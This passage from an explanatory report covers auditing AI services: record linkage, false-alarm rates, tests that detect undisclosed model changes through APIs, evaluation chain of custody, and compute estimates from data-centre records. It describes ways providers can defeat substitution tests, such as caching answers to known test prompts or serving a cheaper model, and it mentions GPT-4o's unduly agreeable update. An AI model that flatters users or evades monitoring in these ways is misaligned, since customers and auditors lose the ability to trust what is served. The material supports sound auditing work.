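The second condition often fails for AI infrastructure. A developer may build several data centres in one county, so records for different buildings share both a name and a place. Suppose that wrong entries with the right name also have the right place 50% of the time, instead of 5%. Agreement on place then has a ratio of only 1.9, the combined ratio falls from 13,680 to 1,368, and the probability of a true match drops from 58% to 12%.

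Analysts nevertheless assume independence in most work, partly because they seldom know m and u in advance. Under that assumption, Fellegi and Sunter could estimate everything from the two files themselves when they compared three fields. Counting how often the fields agree gives seven equations, enough to solve for three values of m, three of u and the number of true matches. If the fields can depend on each other in any way, there are fifteen unknowns, too many for seven equations to determine. *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016) describes models that allow for some dependence but require further assumptions.

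Fellegi and Sunter believed that their procedure would tolerate dependence fairly well if the files contained enough identifying information. Patient files, with birth dates and telephone numbers, often do. A procurement notice with a company name, a city and a vague description of the work contains much less, so a reviewer should look for another field before trusting the score.

### Measuring false and missed matches

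One way to estimate how many matches are false is to use the matching program's scores. If it gives 100 pairs a 95% chance each, about five should be wrong. In *False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage*, Robach, Hof and van de Wiel (2025) cite studies in which these scores were too high, which made the estimate too low. They propose adding invented records to the larger file instead. An invented record has no true partner, so any match it receives is false.

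To estimate how many matches are false, an investigator might add 1,000 invented projects to a list of 10,000 real ones. If five invented projects receive a match, about 50 of the real ones probably have a false match, since there are ten times as many of them. If the program matched 200 real projects, about a quarter of those matches are false. The invented records must resemble real entries that have no partner, and there must be few enough of them not to affect how the real ones are matched. The test works with any matching program, even one whose inner workings the investigator cannot see.

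Planted records do not reveal missed matches, but a reliable identifier on some records can help to find them. *Record linkage without patient identifiers* took laboratory tests that had barcodes in two South African health databases and checked how well other fields would have found the same pairs. Contract numbers could serve the same purpose in procurement files. The South African study had to assume that barcodes were missing at random, but contract numbers may well be missing most often from the messiest records.

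Missed matches also tend to cluster. Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, compared a version of the Fellegi–Sunter method with 62,000 pairs that people had reviewed by hand. Across age groups and databases, the method found between 70% and 97% of the true matches, and it did worst where fields were missing or contradictory. With AI records, it would probably miss more matches among small operators and in places that publish little. The hand review was also imperfect, since two reviewers agreed on 96.1% of pairs and a third person decided the rest.

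### Matching with language models

A language model can recognise that "OpenAI Public Sector LLC" and "OpenAI" are related without anyone writing a rule for it. In *Beyond Scale and Generation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three designs by training Qwen3 models 1,215 times on nine datasets of products, publications, books and films. The first design turns each record into a separate list of numbers, then measures how close the two lists are. The second processes both records together and outputs a score. The third also processes them together, but generates the word "yes" or "no".

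With the largest models, of eight billion parameters, the separate design scored 81.5, the design that outputs a score got 84.1, and the yes-or-no design got 87.7, on a scale where 100 means no false or missed matches. The separate design is still useful for blocking, because the program can compute each record's numbers once and reuse them. The yes-or-no design's advantage came almost entirely from two of the nine datasets. In one of them, 82% of the matching pairs in the test had combinations of fields that did not occur in training, and the yes-or-no design scored 91.5, against 65.1 for the model that outputs a score. An investigator comparing permits with contracts faces much the same problem, because the two kinds of document have few fields in common.

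Larger models were not always better. On the other unusual dataset, the second design's score fell from 97.6 with the smallest model to 85.0 with the largest. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models relied more on shortcuts and declared too many matches when different items had the same title. This mistake is easy to make with AI model names, because the names of two different systems may differ only by a short suffix or one digit.

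A model that answers only "yes" also gives no match weight, so the investigator cannot combine the answer with the prior odds or send only the doubtful pairs to a person. *Structured Multi-Step Reasoning for Entity Matching Using Large Language Model* (2025) asks the model to compare words, then fields, then whole records, which gives a reviewer intermediate comparisons to check. The investigator still has to measure the error rate independently of the model, for instance with planted records.

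### Why most alarms can be false

Correctly matched records can still disagree for innocent reasons, and the base rate matters a great deal here too. Suppose an investigator checks 1,000 AI systems, 2% of which have changed without disclosure. The check, which might be a statistical test on a service's answers or a comparison of two databases, detects 80% of the changes and wrongly flags 5% of the unchanged systems.

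| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed change | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No undisclosed change | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 alarms, about 25%, are true. The check is reasonably good, but most of its alarms are false because unchanged systems outnumber changed ones by 49 to 1. If 20% of the systems had changed, 80% of the check's alarms would be true. Nobody knows the real base rate of undisclosed changes, so an investigator should calculate the share of true alarms for several plausible base rates before accusing anyone.

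False matches add false alarms, because records of two different systems will nearly always disagree. If 100 of the 1,000 comparisons rest on false matches and all 100 raise an alarm, there are about 158 alarms, of which only 14 are true. The share of true alarms falls from 25% to 9%. Checking the match is therefore often the easiest way to resolve a discrepancy.

A second record can raise the share of alarms that are true from about 25% to about 84%. This assumes that it has the same error rates as the first record and is independent of it. On average, it then confirms 12.8 of the 16 true alarms (80%) and 2.45 of the 49 false ones (5%). Each alarm has a ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16, which adds four points to the match weight.

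Requiring alarms from both records lowers the share of changes detected from 80% with one record to 64%. If the second record does not confirm the first alarm, the probability of an undisclosed change falls to about 6%.

### Copies and independent records

All of this depends on the second record being independent of the first. If someone copied it from the first, it repeats every true alarm and every false one, so the investigator still has 16 true alarms among 65, even though each alarm now appears in two records. A perfect copy therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and a weight of zero.

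Records about AI often copy one another. HigherGov's page on the OpenAI agreement reproduces the defence department's announcement, including the $200 million figure, so the two pages count as one piece of evidence for that figure. OpenAI's announcement, which gives the same amount as a ceiling, is separate evidence because OpenAI had its own knowledge of the contract. In Southaven, MZX Tech gave the state the details of its turbines. The state's order is an official record held independently of the company, but it would probably repeat any error in the company's count, so aerial photographs would be a better check.

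Partial copying also makes a second record much less useful. If the second record copies the first in half of all cases and is independent in the rest, the share of true alarms rises only to 36%, compared with 84% when the records are fully independent. Observers who have never seen each other's logs can also share a cause of error. For example, two customers may both notice slower answers because of the same network fault.

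In its *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI describes six sources for the power capacity of OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas. Some are direct reports, while others are calculations from the cooling equipment or the number of chips. Their figures range from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Agreement between such different methods is better evidence than six articles citing one press release. It is still weaker than six fully independent measurements would be, because Epoch AI partly tuned its cooling model to fit other estimates of the same kind as those it is now compared with. How much two sources support each other depends on where each figure came from and whether one mistake could have produced both.

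### Estimating what nobody found

Matching can also help estimate how many changes have escaped notice, using a technique called capture–recapture that comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and then count the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose one team searches archived documentation and finds 30 undisclosed changes. Another team searches customers' logs and finds 20, of which 10 are also on the first list. The second team has found a third of the changes known to the first team. If it also found a third of all changes, there must be 60 in total:

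30 × 20 ÷ 10 = 60

Together, the teams have found 40 different changes, so about 20 remain undiscovered. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. Even if every assumption holds, chance alone makes any total from about 40 to 77 plausible.

The larger problem is that the searches may not be independent, because some changes, such as the replacement of a famous model, are easy for everyone to find. Suppose there are 20 prominent changes and 120 obscure ones. The first team finds 15 prominent changes and 15 obscure ones, and the second finds 12 prominent changes and 8 obscure ones. If the searches are independent within each group, the teams share 9 prominent changes and 1 obscure one. The teams have again found 30 and 20 changes, with 10 in common, so the formula again gives 60, but the true number is 140. Estimating the two groups separately would give the correct total if the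 investigator knew which changes were prominent.

If one team follows up the other's leads, the overlap also grows and the estimate becomes too low. If the teams split the work, with one covering American companies and the other Chinese ones, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. Matching errors also change the estimate. It rises to 75 if the investigator recognises only 8 of the 10 shared changes, and falls to 50 if the investigator recognises all 10 but adds two false matches.

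Searches for data centres are probably dependent in the first way. Epoch AI notes that larger sites are more likely to attract reports, and it found some sites while examining their neighbours. It instead estimates its coverage by comparing the computing capacity in its database with total chip sales. On 3 December 2026 it put its coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. This method avoids the problem of overlapping searches, but it depends on the sales estimate and doesn't show how many sites are missing.

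### Finding the date of a change

A series of records over time can show when something changed, which helps an investigator look for a matching announcement. The list of turbines in the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's order is one example. After a first batch of 18 in August 2025, the monthly arrivals from September to mid-July were 0, 0, 3, 5, 1, 0, 7, 9, 15, 2 and 9.

A simple way to find a change point is to subtract the average, here 4.6, from each month's figure and keep a running total. The total falls while arrivals are below average and rises while they are above it, so its lowest point marks the likely change. The total for the turbines is lowest, at −18.8, at the end of February 2026, and then climbs back to zero. Arrivals averaged 1.5 a month before that point and 8.4 after it.

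The investigator can test whether chance could produce such a pattern by shuffling the monthly figures many times and counting how often the running total gets as far from zero as it does in the original order. Eleven months is a short series, and turbines arrive in batches, so some shuffled versions would look similar. The list also omits any turbine that left the site before July. The estimated date is close to 11 March, when the state issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines, but the timing alone does not explain why the temporary ones arrived faster.

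Watching a series continuously creates many more chances for a false alarm. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes and the tests are independent. Investigators can require a larger shift, or wait until several weeks in a row show a shift in the same direction. Either precaution delays the discovery of a real change and may miss one that the company reverses within days.

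## Can outsiders tell that the model behind a service has changed?

Anyone with access to an AI service can build a record of its behavior by sending it the same questions every day and storing the answers. Researchers have developed several statistical tests for such records, some of which cost less than a dollar a year per service. The best tests can detect very small changes but are much less useful for identifying the cause.

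### Building a record of behaviour

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. If token i has score z_i, its probability is

exp(z_i/T) ÷ the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j

At a sampling temperature near zero, a model almost always picks the highest-scoring token, but at temperature 1 it picks less likely tokens fairly often. Two different answers to the same question therefore don't show that the model has changed. The investigator needs to collect many answers from each period and test whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

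For each request, the record should include the exact prompt, the time, the settings, the host, the model name that the API returned and the full answer. Some services also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which are worth storing because outsiders cannot recover them later. The investigator should keep everything within their control the same. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, used one prompt, one account and one network address for two months, so that any variation had to come from the provider.

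The investigator also needs baseline answers to compare with the service's current ones. Earlier answers from the same service can show whether it has changed. Answers from the investigator's own copy of a model can show whether a host is serving the model it advertises, but the investigator can run a copy only if the model's weights are published.

Early studies mostly used exam-style questions. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 several months apart and found that the models had improved at some tasks and become worse at others. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that these were openly different versions, so the study measured the effects of known updates. A later project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

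### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the text of the answers. It counts the positions at which two answers contain the same token, and compares pairs from the same period with pairs from different periods:

distance = similarity within period A + similarity within period B − 2 × similarity between A and B

Suppose two answers from the same month, whether March or June, agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, but an answer from March and one from June agree at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the model has not changed, the month attached to each answer is an arbitrary label. The investigator can therefore shuffle the labels a thousand times and count how often the distance is at least 6. If this happens in fewer than 5% of the shuffles, chance is an unlikely explanation.

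In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia and collected about ten continuations of each. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that ran at lower numerical precision or put a hidden statistical mark in their text. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. After a single pass of further training on 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test used Wikipedia passages. This helps because investigators seldom know what subject the further training covered.

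The team then tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models through nine hosts in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. A service failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions. The false-alarm rate was 1%, so chance alone would flag fewer than one of the 31 services on average. Answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were, and they were less varied than the original's. A host that ignored the requested temperature could produce the same pattern without replacing the model. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test.

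Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried to defeat this test by mixing answers from large Llama models with answers from compressed, 8-bit versions of the same models. When a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate. For smaller models, the detection rate stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the compressed version. Collecting more answers would improve detection but cost more. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses mixing in relays, which pass customers' requests on to models. It estimates what share of the requests goes to a substitute, using a benchmark of 16 models from ten families.

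### Testing a single token

Log probabilities contain more information than text because they show how close the model came to choosing a different token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent services the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and stored the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. These values vary slightly even between identical requests, so the method averages them over each period. If one token's average moves from −0.5 to −0.8 and another's from −1.2 to −0.9, the mean absolute difference is 0.3. Shuffling the period labels again shows whether chance could explain that difference.

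To measure sensitivity, the researchers created 290 altered versions of five open models by training them slightly, deleting weights or adding noise. They reported the AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher test score than an unchanged one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a set of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with log-probability tracking, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with Model Equality Testing. Model Equality Testing scored low partly because the benchmark includes many very small changes.

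The main weakness is that these tests need access that many services don't provide. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned log probabilities. Companies can also make single-token tests harder. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, although its own API still accepted requests for one.

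A second study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), detects changes without log probabilities. The researchers searched for prompts on which a model's two most likely next tokens are practically tied. Suppose a small update moves the two tokens' scores apart by 0.01. At temperature 1, the probability of the leading token rises from 50% to only 50.25%, and an investigator would need hundreds of thousands of answers to notice. At temperature 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%, so a handful of answers is enough. If one token had a clear lead before the update, a low temperature would hide the change, because the model would keep choosing the same token.

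To find tied prompts, the researchers sent each candidate three times at temperature zero and kept those that produced more than one answer. For most services this took fewer than 1,500 requests. They recorded 50 reference answers to each of five prompts, then collected three new answers to each prompt at every check.

Three answers to one prompt would be too few, because two tied tokens behave like a fair coin, and three tosses all match a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is 0.25^5, or about one in 1,000. On altered open models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year. The researchers found at least one tied prompt for 78% of the 131 commercial services they tried. The search failed on two services because Amazon's Bedrock hid the reasoning the model wrote before its answer.

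### Word counts and other features of the text

In *You've Changed* (2025), Dima, Foulds and colleagues measured features such as word count, vocabulary and emotional tone in thousands of invented reviews, news stories and tweets. They compared samples with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 40% of the reviews from March and 55% of those from June are shorter than 100 words, the gap at that length is 15 percentage points.

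Collecting thousands of texts takes time, and the provider may switch models halfway through. To simulate this, Dima and colleagues mixed texts from two older OpenAI models. With 11,000 texts in each sample, comparing word counts detected a difference of three percentage points in the samples' mix of models 97% of the time, but never detected a difference of two points.

Researchers added a sentence to the system prompt of Llama 3 70B calling it the "darkest and saddest LLM ever", after an instruction to ignore the sentence. The average sentiment score of its book reviews fell from 0.58 to 0.42. The score also fell, to 0.48, when the sentence called it the brightest and happiest instead. The test detected both edits, but anyone who guessed the wording from the direction of the shift would have been wrong about the second.

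Text features are much less useful for detecting compression. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit versions, but they were right only 49% to 52% of the time. Benchmark questions hardly helped, as Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, at full precision and 77.8% when compressed. Asking a model what it is worked even less well. The models usually named their family correctly but not their size or precision, and a one-line system prompt often stopped other developers' models from identifying themselves correctly.

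| Test | Access needed | Requests | Accuracy | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | About 250 answers per period | Finds 77.4% of changes (median) with 5% false alarms | Substituting only a small share of answers |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 10 or more one-token answers per period | AUC 0.915 | Withholding log probabilities; recognising the test prompt |
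| Tied prompts | Text; temperature near zero | Usually under 1,500 to find a tied prompt, 250 for reference, then 15 per check | AUC 0.9 | Absence of ties; hidden reasoning; recognising the test prompts |
| Text features | Text | 11,000 to 22,000 texts per period | Finds a 3-point shift in a mixture 97% of the time | Smaller shifts; probably compression |
| Benchmark questions | Text | About 1,000 short answers per period | AUC 0.878 | Using the advertised model only for known questions |

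### Comparing the record with changelogs

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 services hourly for more than four months in 2025. Because hourly tests create many chances for a false alarm, they counted only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above a service's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 services. All but three involved open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable because the weights are public.

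The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier shifts. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The 37 shifts therefore remain discrepancies, and the rate of about 0.9 per service per year is an estimate of how often outputs shift, not how often companies conceal an update.

The study of tied prompts was more successful at matching its results to a public record. It checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One was at Together AI, whose changelog for 29 January 2026 records that requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters now went to a different one with 14 billion. Two other changes involved a DeepSeek model at the hosts Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected requests for the same model on 23 January, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest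 that these two hosts may have made a similar switch. This match is much weaker because Together AI's changelog doesn't cover changes at other hosts.

The investigator can search the changelog for entries between the last date on which answers fitted the old pattern and the first on which they fitted the new one. Entries from shortly afterwards are also worth checking, since companies may publish them late. Archived copies of the page can show whether the company added an entry only after users complained. If the changelog lists a new model but the stored answers show no shift, the update may not have reached that service yet, or the test may be too weak to detect it.

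### How much documentation there is to compare

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard measures how far public documentation allows such comparisons. It covers nine developers and seven hosts, with 29 questions on matters such as version names, changelogs and safety evaluations, and four more for hosts only. One person scored the companies, using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author audited the evidence, which had more than 270 entries, but did not score the companies again. Where no company met a criterion, Abraham and Bucknall looked for counterexamples, so those findings are probably more reliable than the finer distinctions between companies.

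| What the developer provides | Developers |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 of 9 |
| Public release notes or changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| Documented names that refer to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A central list showing which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way for outsiders to link a served model to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |

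The average developer scored 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI scored the most points, 23, but Cohere had a slightly higher percentage because the chatbot questions did not apply to it. Changelogs were most complete for new models and prices. Only three or four of the nine developers (the paper gives both figures) documented changes in behaviour version by version, and two flagged changes relevant to safety. None of the seven developers with both a chatbot and an API said which snapshot the chatbot used, so a record built through an API may not apply to the app of the same name.

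### The chain of custody

A safety evaluation applies to the model tested. To rely on it later, a customer or regulator needs a chain of custody, an unbroken and checkable link from that model to the one the company now serves. OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-5 refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Abraham and Bucknall could not establish which snapshot had produced the published results.

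Anthropic came closest to linking the model it tested to the one it serves. It states in its document for Claude Opus 4.7 that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, which has a fixed name in the API. But some results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. A matching name would also not prove that the weights, system prompt and filters are the ones Anthropic tested, because Anthropic supplies the name. Replicate, which hosts models, offers a stronger link by identifying each version with a code calculated from its contents.

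A model that its developer has withdrawn may still be available from another company. Cohere withdrew one of its Command R models from its own API in September 2025, but Amazon's Bedrock continued to serve it until August 2026. Services that run the same model also behave similarly, but not identically. In the tied-prompt study, a prompt that was tied at one host was more likely to be tied at another host of the same model (an odds ratio of 2.40), but there was almost no such relationship between different models (1.07). An investigator should therefore keep a separate baseline for each host.

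A second audit, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), reviewed the documentation of seven developers and six hosts and also found no complete chain of custody at any of them. This agreement supports the finding, but both audits relied on public documentation, so they could have missed the same private arrangements.

The ICML audit also included four small probes of services in use. They covered answers that steered users away from unsafe requests without refusing, differences between services offering DeepSeek V3, differences between languages within one service, and changes over 30 days of repeated testing with randomness switched off. Behaviour varied in all four. The specific cause could not be determined from the audit because no provider had tied its service to a particular evaluated model.

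Ristea and Mavroudis propose the term "referential security" for the wider problem. They call a name stable within a context, such as a period, a region or a group of users, if it always leads to the same configuration there. A safety claim that relies on an unstable name is "unbound". It may be true of the system tested, but later readers cannot tell which system that was.

Each answer from OpenAI's older API comes with a code that, according to OpenAI, identifies the configuration that produced the answer. One study examined these codes across 69,600 requests to six model names. Even the most stable name, a snapshot dated May 2024, returned 37 different codes, and the alias "gpt-4.1" returned 223. No single code accounted for more than 18.8% of the answers from any model.

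These figures show that one dated name can cover more than one configuration, but the models may have behaved the same. OpenAI does not document exactly what the code covers, and a new code might mean only that a different server answered. The codes can still help match names. Of the 129 codes from the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, 121 also appeared under the plain name "gpt-4o", while none of the codes from the other two GPT-4o snapshots did. This fits OpenAI's documentation, which says that alias pointed to the August snapshot.

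### Did the developer change the model?

In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI later explained that a training update had given too much weight to users' short-term approval, and it reversed the update within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the model kept the same name throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not tell whether their results still applied.

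A similar suspicion about Anthropic later that year would have been wrong, because infrastructure faults had made Claude's answers worse. The faults went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Some requests had gone to wrongly configured servers, and customers would have struggled to tell that problem from a worse model.

Several other causes can make a service's outputs shift while the developer's weights stay the same:

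- **Randomness.** Temperature makes answers vary by design. Servers also process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can slightly alter the rounding of the calculations, so traffic from other users can affect an answer even at temperature zero.
- **Hardware and software.** Cai and colleagues found that the same model produced different log probabilities on two types of Nvidia chip and in two common software packages. With random choice switched off, commercial hosts' answers to 100 questions never exactly matched those of a local copy.
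- **Number precision.** A host can compress a model to save money without involving the developer.
- **Routing.** A service may divide requests between several versions, and the shares may change with demand.
- **Prompts and filters.** In 2025 the version of Grok on X had three incidents involving altered system prompts. Its operators blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Even a change in how a service displays text can trigger an alarm. In one of the 37 shifts found by log-probability tracking, the tokens at the host Chutes changed while their probabilities stayed the same. The service had probably made a superficial change to how it converts tokens into text.

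A very sensitive test does not help to distinguish between these causes. If log-probability tracking is as likely to raise an alarm after a change of weights as after a change of infrastructure, such as new chips, the alarm has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the relative odds of the two causes unchanged. If infrastructure changes are four times as common as weight changes, they are still four times as likely to be the cause after an alarm. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues accept that their method cannot separate the two, but argue that companies should disclose any systematic change in outputs because it can affect research and applications.

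This argument is reasonable for researchers who need to reproduce a result exactly, but less convincing for most customers, because log-probability tracking can detect a single step of further training, which may have no practical effect. Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with accuracy on programming problems and found that it explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between services. A statistical shift is therefore not enough to establish what Abraham and Bucknall call a silent update, which requires a material effect on users. The threshold for the drift trigger they propose would be hard to set for the same reason. A sensible procedure is to run the cheap test continuously and follow each alarm with a larger set of questions about the tasks that matter.

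Further comparisons can narrow down the cause. If several hosts offer the same open-weight model and only one host's answers change, the developer is probably not the cause. The investigator can also run the published weights at several levels of precision and see which version the host's answers resemble most. A new filter should mainly affect answers on sensitive subjects, whereas new weights usually affect answers on unrelated subjects as well. If the service routes requests between models, the answers may fall into two distinct groups whose shares change over time. None of these patterns is conclusive, and most of the comparisons are impossible for closed models available from a single company.

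These tests also work less well if the provider recognises them. A provider could store the old model's answers to familiar prompts, or send known benchmark questions to the advertised model, and use a cheaper model for all other requests. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend that testers vary their accounts and locations and make their requests resemble ordinary traffic. This makes evasion harder, but it also varies conditions that the investigator had tried to keep constant.

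A model's stated reasons for refusing a request do not establish why it refused, either. The LessWrong forum post *the name is not the model* compares two routes to a model through OpenRouter. About a tenth of the refusals on one route cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the tester's system prompt, while none on the other route did. The tester could not determine whether the model had invented the rule or a hidden part of the service had supplied it.

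## Can outside records show how much compute a developer uses?

Outsiders who want to estimate a developer's compute have to start with the equipment, because they can learn almost nothing about the compute used to build a model by sending it questions. A large data centre needs land, electricity, cooling and tens of thousands of chips, and planners, utilities, suppliers and investors keep records of their part. These records are far better evidence of how much computing a site could do than of how much it actually does.

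### What the records measure

Epoch AI relies heavily on satellite images for its database of AI data centres. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are frequent enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. To count the fans on a cooling unit, Epoch AI buys much sharper images from commercial vendors, with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. Analysts can usually tell an AI data centre from a warehouse by the cooling equipment outside, the rows of backup generators and the substation. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but are harder to assess because they have no obvious fans outside.

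Cooling equipment on a roof doesn't prove that the chips below it are switched on. Thermal cameras on drones or aircraft can help identify running generators by their heat, but each image covers only the moment it was taken.

Permits are available earlier than satellite images and contain more detail. Diesel generators and gas turbines pollute the air, so their owners normally need an air permit. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy and data centre projects, found that these permits often list turbine models and capacities that press releases leave out. It then used satellite images to check whether construction had begun. This check is necessary because a permit describes a plan, and plans can change. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025. Backup generator capacity can also understate a site's power demand. Companies often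 install enough to cover peak demand, but at the largest sites, backup capacity increasingly falls far short of it.

Requests to a utility for power sometimes become public. *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk’s lofty...* (Mathews, 2025) reported in January 2025 that the city's utility was still working to meet xAI's first requests when the company announced a rapid expansion. Meter readings would be better evidence of use, but utilities generally keep a single customer's consumption confidential, and public statistics combine many customers. Grid data also omit power that a company generates for itself. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) reported that xAI installed gas turbines because the grid could not deliver enough electricity in time. Even complete grid records would therefore have missed much of the company's supply.

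Outsiders mostly have to estimate chip shipments, and the totals don't show where the chips went. Epoch AI uses estimates of which company owns which chips and assumes that a chip goes into use about three months after it is sold. It therefore assumes that a Google data centre opening in early 2026 holds a mix of Google's sixth- and seventh-generation chips.

Many developers rent their computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic have deals with cloud companies such as Oracle and Amazon, but the arrangement for a particular site is often secret. Someone who accurately estimates a building's capacity may therefore still not know which developer uses it, or how much of it that developer uses.

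Company accounts provide a rough check on the physical estimates. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power (the power that reaches the computers) costs about $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networks. A company that reports $2.6 billion of new servers could have added about 100 megawatts. The accounts would not show where those servers are, and a developer that rents its computing reports a running cost instead of equipment. Loans and leases can also mean that a company pays for a site before or after it opens.

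| Record | What it measures | When it becomes available | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Construction, cooling equipment, generators | Days to weeks after the image | Anyone, but sharp images cost money |
| Thermal images | Which generators are running | The same day | Whoever flies the camera, and the public if they publish |
| Building and air permits | Planned buildings; number and size of generators | Usually months before operation | Often public, depending on the place |
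| Grid connection requests | Maximum power requested | Months or years before the supply | The utility; sometimes the public |
| Electricity meter data | Power drawn from the grid | At once for the utility; combined totals much later | The utility and its customer |
| Chip shipments | Number and type of chips | About a quarter before the chips start work | Seller and buyer; others estimate |
| Cloud contracts | Who rents capacity | When a party announces the deal, if ever | The parties |
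| Company accounts | Spending on equipment or rented computing | Weeks after each quarter | Anyone, for listed companies |

### From megawatts to operations

Two formulas turn a site's power into an estimate of training compute:

chips = site power ÷ (overhead × power per chip)

compute = chips × speed × utilisation × time

The overhead is the ratio of the site's total power to its IT power, and it accounts for cooling and power losses. Epoch AI normally assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. Power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the server, memory and network. For many servers, Epoch AI estimates power per chip by multiplying the chip's rated power by 1.74, so a chip rated at 800 watts needs about 1.4 kilowatts. Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that a program achieves. It is always well below 100% in large training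 runs, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from one another.

Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts, with an overhead of 1.25 and 1.4 kilowatts per chip. It can run about 57,000 chips:

100,000 kW ÷ (1.25 × 1.4 kW) ≈ 57,143

If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, and the site trains a model for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 35% utilisation, the total is

57,143 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations

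An outsider would not know the utilisation, or how much of the site the developer used for training. If utilisation could be anywhere from 20% to 50%, and the training share anywhere from 25% to 100%, the total is between about 2.2 × 10^25 and 2.2 × 10^26 operations. The whole range is above the EU's notification threshold of 10^25, so if all of the training went into one model, an investigator could reasonably ask whether the provider had notified the Commission. The threshold of 10^26 used in California and New York falls inside the range, so this evidence cannot show whether the model counts as a frontier model in those states. The site would pass 10^26 operations in about 40 days at the top of the range and in more than a year at the bottom.

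The "one model" condition matters because the legal thresholds apply to each model's compute, while power records cover a whole site. A developer could train five smaller models at one site without any of them reaching a threshold, or spread one large training run over several sites that each appear too small to reach one.

The chip's speed is public but easy to get wrong by a factor of two. Nvidia's data sheets normally give the speed "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some calculations and that most training does not use. The speed also depends on the number format. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit speed and halves it where the data sheet assumes sparsity.

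Chip names cause a similar problem. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 processors, and a GB200 NVL72 server contains 72 B200s, or 36 GB200s. Epoch AI has found that when industry sources mention 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips", they usually mean 50,000 B200s. An investigator would count twice as many processors by reading "chips" as superchips, or 72 times as many by reading it as servers.

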